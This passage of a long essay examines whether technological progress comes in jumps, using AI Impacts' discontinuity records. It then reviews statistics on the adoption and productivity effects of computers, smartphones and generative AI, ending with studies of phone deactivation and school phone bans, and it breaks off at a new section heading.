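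Jumps often came with a lasting change in the growth rate. By Grace's rough count, the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If the pattern holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming, but Grace says that someone should check the pattern before relying on it.

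### How steady progress can produce a jump

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic. A vehicle can set a speed record for crossing an ocean only if it gets all the way across.

The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have kept up that speed across the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the shortest crossing was some 1,600 miles, and early aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet. Engineers improved both speed and range over the next sixteen years without affecting the Atlantic record until June 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) counts this as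 351 years of progress, although aeroplanes had been getting faster all along.

For missiles, the requirement was even stricter. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engines stop. Ignoring air and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees travels a distance of v²/g, where v is its launch speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it must launch at about 5 kilometres a second, with a forward speed of about 7,000 knots. The fastest crossing by aeroplane in AI Impacts' data up to 1957 was at 288 knots. A missile could not have beaten that record by only a small margin, because a missile that slow would have fallen short. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that a missile slow enough to avoid a jump of a century's progress would have come down within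 300 kilometres.

The Soviet R-7 missile first flew an intercontinental distance in August 1957. By Grace's rough calculation, such missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aeroplane speeds, so anyone following both could have predicted a jump, though not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone.

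### Famous inventions and forgotten jumps

The record closest to the history of the internet is the amount of data that cables can carry across the Atlantic. Between 1956 and 2018, it never jumped more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020). Growth sped up between 1996 and 2001, when investors put large sums into telecommunications, and then stagnated for about fifteen years. The case of optical fibre is less clear. It arrived 27 years early according to one exponential fit to a longer record, but not early at all according to a steeper curve that fits the data better. AI Impacts added a notice in 2023 that the study contains uncorrected errors, but thinks that the overall conclusion probably still holds. People could therefore experience the web as a revolution even though cable capacity grew fairly regularly.

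Chess programs improved even more regularly. IBM's Deep Blue made headlines in 1997 by beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to ten years of progress in the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. The most noticeable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came when the organisation running the tests introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same time.

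AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012, is harder to judge. It got 16.4% of the images wrong, whereas every entrant in the two previous years had got at least 25% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates this improvement to three, four or six years of progress, depending on how one transforms the error rate. None of these figures is very reliable, because only two earlier contests define the trend. Chess and image labelling were the only AI measures in the investigation, and neither covers the language models of the 2020s.

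Older inventions are hard to assess for similar reasons. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* estimates that the rate of book production in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. Growth sped up greatly, but the estimates are fifty or a hundred years apart, too far apart to show whether output jumped in any one year. The price of books in England also dropped sharply, but the economic historian Gregory Clark, who compiled the prices, found only 32 from before 1450, so the earlier trend is uncertain.

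Doctors adopted penicillin quickly, and deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply in the 1940s. But the sharpest drop came around 1940, before American companies produced penicillin in quantity, and equalled only five years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) also cites a 1962 medical review, which reported that the older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. Perhaps only a quarter received enough to be cured, because the course took about a year and could poison them. Penicillin took about eight days, and its main advantage was that patients could bear to finish the treatment, which a measure of cure rates alone would miss. AI Impacts studied only syphilis, so these results don't show what penicillin did for infected wounds or pneumonia.

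Several of the large jumps, however, changed very little. The *Great Eastern*, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. Its owners hoped to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its first voyage to America took in $120,000, though the company had expected $700,000. Shipbuilders did not launch a longer ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it could hit nothing smaller than a city and wore out its barrels quickly.

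The first Atlantic telegraph cable impressed people for a few weeks, and New Yorkers held a parade for it. But Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to send, and at that speed anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. After about 400 messages, an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and destroyed the cable's insulation, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). AI Impacts bases its jump of 2,085 years on the time needed to send 140 characters, a length it admits is somewhat arbitrary. The 1866 cable produced a smaller jump, but it gave the two continents a lasting connection and did far more for trade.

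Grace's impression is that fame and discontinuity are only loosely connected, though nuclear weapons have both. The investigation's results partly explain why the connection is weak. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7, counting doubtful ones. A rich or determined builder can push one feature far beyond what customers need, but making the whole product more useful is harder and usually more important.

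### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts chose most of its cases because somebody thought they might be discontinuous. It therefore treats the 32% as, at best, an upper limit on the chance that a technology picked at random will jump.

The early data are also thin. The standard calculation makes Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, a discontinuity of 1,465 years, because he crossed the ocean faster than on his first. AI Impacts attributes this to experience, luck and the fact that he now knew where he was going. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins also appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, possibly because nobody recorded the machines that came before them. The robustness check is meant to remove such cases. Of the 29 events that produced a jump of a century or more in some trend, only ten passed, so the headline result relies heavily on the researchers' judgement.

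The assumed shape of the trend also matters. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record for ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest ships of the Royal Navy. On an exponential trend, the ship was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 years early by weight. But the naval record fits a hyperbola better, a curve that rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at a definite date, and on that curve the ship was only about 11 to 13 years early.

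The smaller figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the hyperbola for cargo capacity becomes infinite around 1869. By that curve, no ship in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years early, however large it was. The curve then failed completely, since the *Great Eastern* kept her record for decades. It is well established that she was several times larger than her rivals, but not how many years of progress this represents.

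Nuño Sempere independently studied some of the same records and encountered the same problem. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the *Great Eastern* about 40 years early, because Sempere measured length instead of bulk and counted the years until a longer ship appeared. He also looked at the fastest journeys around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year early if one extrapolates travel time in a straight line, and 27.5 years early if one uses its logarithm. The logarithm is more sensible here, because the straight line soon predicts negative travel times.

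Sempere later tried to avoid the bias towards surprising cases. He took 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia, read about each, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the jumps, or 24% of the list, seemed big to him. He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four in 50, or 8%. Among the technologies with a big jump, excluding printing, the first such jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began or after 1750, whichever was later. He turned this into a chance of about 1% a year. For AI, he raised the overall chance of a large, robust jump to about 30%, but said he had no principled way of doing so.

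Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his measurements are weaker because he often had no numbers to go on. He admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. An AI Impacts researcher checked the eight technologies that both projects had examined. Sempere had rated seven as big discontinuities and one as a possible one, but AI Impacts had confirmed only three. The researcher also noted that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover a whole field. A field contains many technologies, so the chance that at least one of them jumped is higher than for any particular one.

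Another critic thought the exercise had little value. The critic argued that anyone with enough hindsight and enough variables to choose from can find a smooth curve behind any event, even a pandemic, and that it would be better to ask whether a change came too fast for other people to respond, as European ships did for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not gone looking for smooth curves, and gave the example of radar in the Second World War. Engineers improved it gradually over several versions, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast, and German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it against them.

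## Statistics on adoption, productivity and work

Sempere's critic wanted to know whether a change came too fast for people to respond. For consumer technologies, that depends largely on how quickly people adopt them, which American surveys have recorded since 1984. Similar surveys now cover generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. Productivity is a harder test than adoption. A technology that transforms work should raise the amount people produce in an hour, but for many years computers didn't seem to.

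### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of the share of people who have one looks like a stretched letter S. The usual formula is the logistic function:

share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling that the share approaches, m is the date when it reaches half the ceiling, and r determines how steep the curve is. The share grows fastest at date m, by K × r ÷ 4 a year. One explanation for the shape is that people copy those who already own the technology, so growth is slow early on, when there are few owners to copy, and slows again later, when few people are left to persuade.

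American smartphone ownership fits this pattern fairly well. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of adults owned a smartphone in May 2011 and 77% in November 2016. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 92% has an annual growth rate (r) of 0.39 and a midpoint in August 2012. It predicts 89% for February 2021 and 91% for September 2023, when Pew found 85% and 90%. At its steepest, the curve rises by about nine percentage points a year. It has no sudden jump, yet the share of adults with a smartphone more than doubled in five and a half years.

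The ceiling of 92% comes from hindsight. In 2012, a forecaster could also have drawn a curve with a ceiling of 60% through the figures for 2011 and 2012.

The logistic curve also applies only to counts of adopters. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* associates the curve with traditional measures like those the economist Zvi Griliches used in his 1957 study of the spread of hybrid corn. Such a count records when a household gets its first telephone, but not the calls it makes afterward, which can keep increasing for decades. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them.

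### Computers, the internet and smartphones by year

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010) covers home computers and home internet connections. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) gives the share of adults who go online anywhere. Together with Pew's smartphone figures, they produce this record for the United States:

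| Year | Households with a computer | Households with internet | Adults who use the internet | Adults who own a smartphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% | – | – | – |
| 1989 | 15% | – | – | – |
| 1993 | 23% | – | – | – |
| 1997 | 37% | 18% | – | – |
| 2000 | 51% | 42% | 52% | – |
| 2003 | 62% | 55% | 61% | – |
| 2009 | – | 69% | 76% | – |
| 2011 | – | – | 79% | 35% |
| 2016 | – | – | 88% | 77% |
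| 2021 | – | – | 93% | 85% |
| 2026 | – | – | 97% | 91% |

Computers did not reach half of American households until 2000, 25 years after the Altair. Smartphones reached half of adults by January 2013, less than six years after the first iPhone went on sale. But 83% of adults already had some kind of mobile phone in May 2011, so most smartphone buyers were replacing a phone they carried anyway, whereas a first computer was a new and expensive object that needed a desk.

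National averages also hide large differences in when people of different ages and incomes went online. In 2000, 70% of Americans aged 18 to 29 used the internet, compared with 14% of those aged 65 or over. The older group didn't pass 50% until 2012. In households earning $75,000 or more, 81% of adults were online in 2000, compared with 34% in households earning under $30,000.

### Generative AI at the same age

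In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) aimed to compare AI with earlier technologies the same number of years after their introduction. They added questions about AI to an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64, modelling the wording on the government's 1984 questions about computers.

The comparison depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary by three economists published by the St. Louis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, counts from each technology's first mass-market version.

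| Technology | Clock starts | Early adoption | Time to reach about 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981, IBM PC | 20% after three years | About 12 years |
| Internet | April 1995, opening to commercial traffic | About 20% after two years | About 5 years |
| Generative AI | November 2022, ChatGPT | 39% after two years | About 2 years |

Generative AI use was 60.8% in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, according to the newest wave of Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. By Pew's figures, the internet took between seven and eight years from April 1995 to reach 60% of adults.

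The exact levels are uncertain. Bick, Blandin and Deming first reported 39.4% for August 2024, but the series they now maintain, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, gives 44.6% for that quarter. The rate then rises to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, a gain of about ten points a year, which is roughly as fast as smartphone adoption at its fastest. The slight fall between spring and August 2026 is within sampling error, so it is too early to say that adoption is leveling off.

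Counting from the Apple II in 1977 would make computer adoption look four years slower still, and counting from Berners-Lee's announcement of the web in 1991 would do the same for the internet. Whichever dates are used, generative AI had the advantage of being easier to try. Bick and colleagues point out that early computer users had to buy expensive hardware and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription, whereas anyone with a connected device could try ChatGPT for free. Generative AI's quick spread is partly a result of the three earlier technologies, and it reflects how cheap AI is to try as well as how useful people find it.

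Generative AI's early lead over computers at work was small. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC, 25% of workers used a computer for their job; in 2024, two years after ChatGPT, 27% used generative AI. The lead has since widened, and according to the Harvard tracker, AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that computers took. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* cites two surveys that show continued growth towards 50% and a third that shows a decline.

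*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 about 18% of firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of workers said they used it. Employees can use a chatbot even if their employer hasn't adopted AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The two series measure different things, so they don't show that adoption by firms tripled in nine months.

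### Having used a tool and relying on it

A person who once asked a chatbot for a recipe and a programmer who works with one all day both count as users. The share of working hours says more about reliance. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* takes these figures from the same survey:

| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
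| Share of all work hours in which workers used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

According to the tracker, workers used AI for 5.3% of their work hours in August 2026 and saved time equal to 2.1% of their work hours. Averaged over users and non-users, that is about two hours of work with AI and 50 minutes saved in a 40-hour week. If all the savings came from those two hours, the same work would have taken almost three hours without AI, so AI cut the time by a little over a quarter. The savings figures are based on workers' own guesses about how much longer the previous week's work would have taken without AI.

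For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI for their job in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% did so in only one out of six. No single task had more than 70% of workers using AI for it. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". They also found that experienced users applied AI to more tasks, which suggests that people learn to use it on one task and then apply it to others. Workers may therefore use AI for more of their tasks even if the number of users stops growing.

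Nine in ten American adults go online every day and 41% say they are online almost constantly, Pew Research Center found in 2025. By contrast, only about a quarter of generative AI users, or roughly 15% of working-age adults, use it daily, according to the Stanford lab. Pew also reported in 2026 that 16% of adults, and 29% of those in households earning under $30,000, own a smartphone but have no broadband at home. Losing the phone could cut many of them off from banks, employers and public offices, whereas few people would lose as much access without a chatbot.

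### Shorter waits between invention and use

Americans often get new technologies early, so they are not typical. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and found that the lag averaged 41 years and was declining. This evidence suggests that the rapid spread of AI continues an old trend toward faster adoption.

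Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies but falling behind in how much they then use them. In their model, these two trends account for most of the change in the world distribution of income over the last two hundred years. A country can have a technology for decades before the technology makes it much richer, and the same was true of factories and offices.

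### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". This is the most famous description of the productivity puzzle, in which American companies spent heavily on computers while output per hour grew much more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Part of the explanation is that computers were not yet widespread. Only a quarter of workers used one at work in 1984, and fewer than one household in six owned one.

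The economic historian Paul David proposed a fuller answer in 1990, using the example of electric power. Thomas Edison's company opened its New York power station in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. They saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them, and the whole system turned even if only one machine was in use. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings and stop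 one without stopping the rest. This required new factories, and owners had little reason to abandon old ones that still made money. Productivity in manufacturing rose quickly only in the 1920s.

Events soon seemed to support David. According to the economist Chad Syverson, American output per hour grew about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994 and 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Economists attributed much of the acceleration to the industries that made computers and chips, and to those that used them heavily, such as retail and wholesale trade. Growth then fell to about 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Over ten years, growth of 2.8% a year raises output per hour by 32%, while growth of 1.3% raises it by 14%.

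The slowdown began before the iPhone, so smartphones didn't cause it, and it continued as smartphone ownership more than doubled between 2011 and 2016. David's account is less helpful here because it could be used to explain away any disappointing decade as a time of preparation. Testing it would require predicting how long the reorganisation should take and what it should look like.

### Gordon's special century and deBoer's Long Boring

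The economist Robert Gordon explains the slowdown differently. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions of roughly 1870 to 1970 changed life more than anything before or since. Electricity, running water, the car, antibiotics and refrigeration transformed the home as well as the workplace, and many of the gains, such as no longer having to carry water from a well, could happen only once.

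The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, uses Gordon's argument to deny that smartphones began a new era. American households spent about half of their budgets on food in 1870 and about 15% in 1970, which freed 35% of the budget for other things. Even if food had become free after 1970, that would have freed only another 15%. DeBoer adds that the maternal death rate fell by 99% between 1900 and 1970, and that deaths at work fell by more than 80%.

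His figures for infants are more open to dispute. About 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday in 1900, 30 in 1950, 20 in 1970 and slightly fewer than 6 today. Counted in lives, most of the progress came before 1970, with 80 fewer deaths per 1,000 births compared with about 14 since. But the death rate has fallen by about 70% since 1970, as much as it did between 1900 and 1950. The same choice between linear and exponential progress changed the size of the jumps in AI Impacts' records. Counting lives suits deBoer's purpose better, since he wants to know when life became safer for most families. Smartphones arrived in the same half-century as the later gains, but that alone doesn't show that they caused them.

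DeBoer, in *The Indoor Plumbing Test*, proposes living for a month without a smartphone, then for a month without running water or a toilet. He expects almost everyone would rather give up the phone. He also writes that most American homes lacked indoor plumbing until the 1960s, but the housing census found complete plumbing in about 55% of homes in 1940 and about 83% in 1960. This error doesn't weaken his argument, since plumbing still became normal within Gordon's century.

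DeBoer also thinks the smartphone mostly refined what people already had. The telephone was more than 130 years old when the iPhone appeared, and people could already buy portable cameras, televisions and navigation devices. His argument is close to Edgerton's rule that a technology matters to the extent that it beats the alternatives. But people behave differently when they always have a camera with them.

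His evidence is strong on health, comfort and freedom from drudgery, but much weaker on whether a way of life ended, because that doesn't depend on how beneficial the new technology was. Someone could choose plumbing over a phone and still agree with Mendelson that ordinary solitude has gone. DeBoer writes that a person transported from 1976 to 2026 would soon find the world quite familiar. That is plausible for kitchens, cars and houses, but less so for how people find partners, follow the news or spend an hour on a train.

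### Free goods and the remade fifth

Another reply to Gordon is that national accounts leave out much of what the internet provides. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services mostly at the prices people pay. Suppose a family used to spend $60 a year on road maps, film and a share of an encyclopedia, and now gets better versions of all three free on a phone. That $60 drops out of GDP even though the family is better off. The accounts count the phone, the data plan and the advertising, but not the value of the free services to their users. Some economists have tried to estimate that value with choice experiments.

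The omission is real but probably too small to explain the slowdown. Syverson calculated in 2017 that if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, American output in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher. Published estimates of the unmeasured benefits of digital technology fell far short of that. Productivity also slowed in dozens of other countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that relied more on information technology. Gordon adds that the accounts also left out enormous gains in his special century, such as the value of lower child mortality. Correcting them for every era might strengthen his case by widening the gap between growth then and growth since.

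The economic historian Brad DeLong offers a way to reconcile modest average growth in productivity with drastic change in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, a draft that he says needs heavy revision. He estimates that in each thirty-year period since 1870, about a fifth of the world economy has become five times as productive, while the other four-fifths have become about 25% more productive. Average productivity therefore doubles in each period, since 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. The fastest-growing fifth changes from one generation to the next, with some overlap.

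This implies a large loss of income for people who keep working in the old way in a leading sector. If their competitors become five times as productive while workers elsewhere gain 25%, the price of their product falls to about a quarter of what it would have been (1.25 ÷ 5), and their income falls to about a quarter of what they could have expected. DeLong thinks that most people, by contrast, see about a fifth of what they consume change completely and the rest change slowly.

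DeLong's numbers show a more gradual change than his claim that the modern economy "changes by puncture, not glide" suggests. A fivefold gain in thirty years is 5.5% a year, which is faster than the modern sector grows in Mokyr's calculation but still gradual. His estimate also counts against deBoer in one respect, because if the decades of the computer and the smartphone remade a fifth of the economy, as earlier generations did, they were not a pause between revolutions. By this estimate, they were not a greater break than the others either. DeLong's numbers are compatible with Gordon's claim that American progress slowed, since they describe the world as a whole.

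### AI's economic record to late 2026

DeLong expects AI to put writers, scholars and other experts in the liberal arts in the next leading fifth. DeBoer replies that most of life is not made of text. He writes that "code cannot insulate your house" and notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year since language models became popular.

Controlled experiments give the clearest evidence of how AI affects productivity, because when researchers give a tool to workers chosen at random, other causes should affect workers with and without it alike. The St. Louis Fed summary of 2024 took 25% as a typical gain from several studies of particular tasks, not all of which were randomised. Because Americans then used AI for so few hours, a gain of that size would raise the productivity of the whole economy by only 0.1% to 0.9%. Bick and colleagues later used workers' own estimates of time saved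 and estimated a potential gain of 1.1%.

The survey's later waves show time savings rising slowly, from 1.6% to 2.2% of work hours in seven quarters, or about a third of a percentage point a year. If workers turned every saved minute into extra output, annual productivity growth would rise by roughly that amount, but some workers probably spend the saved time on breaks. The surge in productivity growth from 1995 to 2004 was about four times as large. A third of a point would be very hard to detect in statistics that often move by more than a point from year to year. DeBoer is right that AI hasn't visibly changed the growth rate, but growth of around 2% is also what one would expect if the survey were correct.

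Total GDP is also a poor guide because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, equal to 1.31% of American GDP, according to TechInformed. The same article describes an Atlanta Fed working paper that found productivity gains, which varied by sector, and limited job losses in the near term.

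Employment figures are also hard to interpret. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, published by HRD America in December 2026, put US unemployment at 4.0% in November and reported that hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000. That rate rules out mass unemployment so far, but it can't show whether AI, interest rates or weak demand caused the stall in hiring. The fall of 6,000 is also far smaller than the margin of error for monthly payrolls.

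To isolate AI's effect on jobs, economists often compare occupations by "exposure score", a prediction of how much of the work AI could affect. If employment falls faster in highly exposed occupations after 2022, AI may be a cause. But Bick and colleagues found in 2026 that these scores explain only 5% to 53% of the differences in actual AI use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers, for example, tend to use AI less than their scores predict. Economists who rely on a poor score may attribute job losses to AI in occupations where few people use it, or miss losses it caused elsewhere.

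Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that companies attributed to AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count depends on what companies choose to announce, and a manager may prefer to cite AI rather than admit to falling sales. It also leaves out people whom companies never hired because software did the work. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. This figure can't be subtracted from the layoff count, because it measures extra jobs at one time, while the layoff count is a total over several years.

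Call centres are a more specific test, because chatbots answer routine questions well. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

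The timing fits AI better than the national job figures do, but it doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Companies had been moving customers to websites and apps for years, and some may have hired too many agents during the pandemic. In the Philippines, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry's own association, cited in The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). Comparing similar call centres with and without chatbots would help separate AI's effect from these other causes, which a worldwide total can't do.

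## Experiments and field studies of the internet and smartphones

Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 without chatbots to see how many call centre jobs would have survived. Researchers studying the internet and smartphones have found partial substitutes for such a rerun. Some take the technology away from randomly chosen people and compare them with people who keep it. Others compare places that got a technology early with places that got it later, where the timing had little to do with the outcome being measured.

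### Taking the technology away

In the autumn of 2018, economists paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 users and asked how much money each would want to stay away. They randomly chose whom to pay from the 61% who would accept less than $102. Those who deactivated their accounts gained about an hour a day. They watched more television alone but saw more of their friends and family, and they knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

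Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 54th percentile. However, the trial excluded the people who valued Facebook most, and nobody knows how they would have fared.

Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, went further and cut off the phone's internet access altogether. Their 467 volunteers agreed to install an app that blocked it for two weeks but left calls, texts and laptops working. Half were to start at once and half two weeks later, with the late starters serving as a comparison group. In the group that started first, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161. When the researchers texted to ask how people felt on a scale from 1 to 10, that group averaged 6.6 and the group still waiting averaged 6.0. People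 whose mobile internet was blocked also spent more time socialising in person, exercising and being in nature.

Castelo and colleagues report an effect size of 0.56 for the improvement in mental health and note that antidepressants have a smaller average effect on depression. This comparison makes the phone block look better than it should. They divided the average change by the spread of individual changes, which is usually narrower than the spread of people's scores. If scores before and after had a correlation of 0.8, dividing by the spread of scores would give an effect of about 0.35. Drug trials also give the comparison group a placebo, whereas these volunteers knew whether their phones were blocked. The finding that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes is weaker still, because 87.5% would do so if each outcome were decided by a coin toss.

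Only 266 of the volunteers set up the app, and 119 kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. People may benefit without complete abstinence, however. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some participants gave up their smartphones and others cut their use by an hour a day. Both groups reported more satisfaction with life and less depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had only cut down.

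### Locked pouches in schools

Unlike these trials, a school ban removes phones from a whole building at once. At least 40 American states have banned or restricted phones during the school day since 2023 (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). Under the strictest common method, pupils carry their phones in magnetically locked fabric pouches that they can't open until they go home.

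*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared schools that adopted phone pouches with similar schools that didn't, for up to three years after adoption. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Location signals from phones on school grounds fell by only about 30%, but those signals include teachers' phones and phones that are switched on and idle. Average test scores hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out a gain of more than about 0.008 standard deviations. Scores rose slightly in high schools, especially in mathematics, and fell slightly in middle schools.

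In November 2026, researchers from Harvard, Dartmouth and the testing organisation NWEA reported on individual pupils' scores instead of school averages. They had data on 3.3 million pupils at 4,600 schools, according to The 74's *Phone bans improve learning, study finds* (2026), and 844 of those schools used pouches, according to Texas Public Radio's *Do school cellphone bans work?* (2026). Scores in the schools that used pouches rose by 0.0087 standard deviations. This is barely above the largest gain that Allcott and colleagues thought possible in their pouch study, so the two results hardly conflict, although the headlines about them were very different.

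Tom Kane, the Harvard economist who led the newer study, translates the gain into one or two extra weeks of learning a year. It sounds much larger in weeks because older pupils' scores rise slowly. If a school year of 36 weeks adds a quarter of a standard deviation, a gain of 0.0087 standard deviations equals about nine days. Kane argues that American pupils began to lose two or three weeks of learning a year around 2013, that strict bans could stop about half of the loss, and that pouches cost only about $25 a pupil. Thomas Dee, who worked on the other study, objects to using a few years of data to project such small estimates into the future. Even if pupils gained 0.0087 standard deviations a year for ten years and kept all of it, the total would be less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which Barshay was taught to regard as quite small.

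Some studies elsewhere have found larger effects. Researchers in India ran a randomised trial with nearly 17,000 students at ten colleges, in which some classes handed in their phones at the door for a semester. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades* describes calmer classrooms. University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* gives the rise in grades as 0.086 standard deviations, ten times the American figure. The comparison classes in India had no restrictions, whereas many American schools without pouches already had some rule against phones. College grades and standardised tests also measure different things. Allcott and colleagues' review of earlier work lists better results after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, and no academic effect in Sweden.

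The American results count against the idea that phones in the classroom caused most of the fall in test scores since 2013, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of phones in general. David Figlio, who studied a ban in Florida, pointed out in The Hechinger Report that pupils may still skimp on homework or stay up late with their phones, which a ban limited to school hours can't prevent.

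In the pouch study, pupils' well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the year schools adopted the pouches, but by the second year afterwards it was 0.16 standard deviations above what the researchers would have expected without them. Suspensions rose by about 16% at first, and that effect faded too. Researchers who stopped after a few months would have concluded that pouches reduce well-being. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the study's economists, suggests in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *National study of school cellphone bans shows benefits are not immediate* that pupils may have begun to play and talk more at lunch and between lessons. A pupil who gave up a phone alone would gain little of this, because the other pupils would still be looking at their screens.

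### Places that got the technology first

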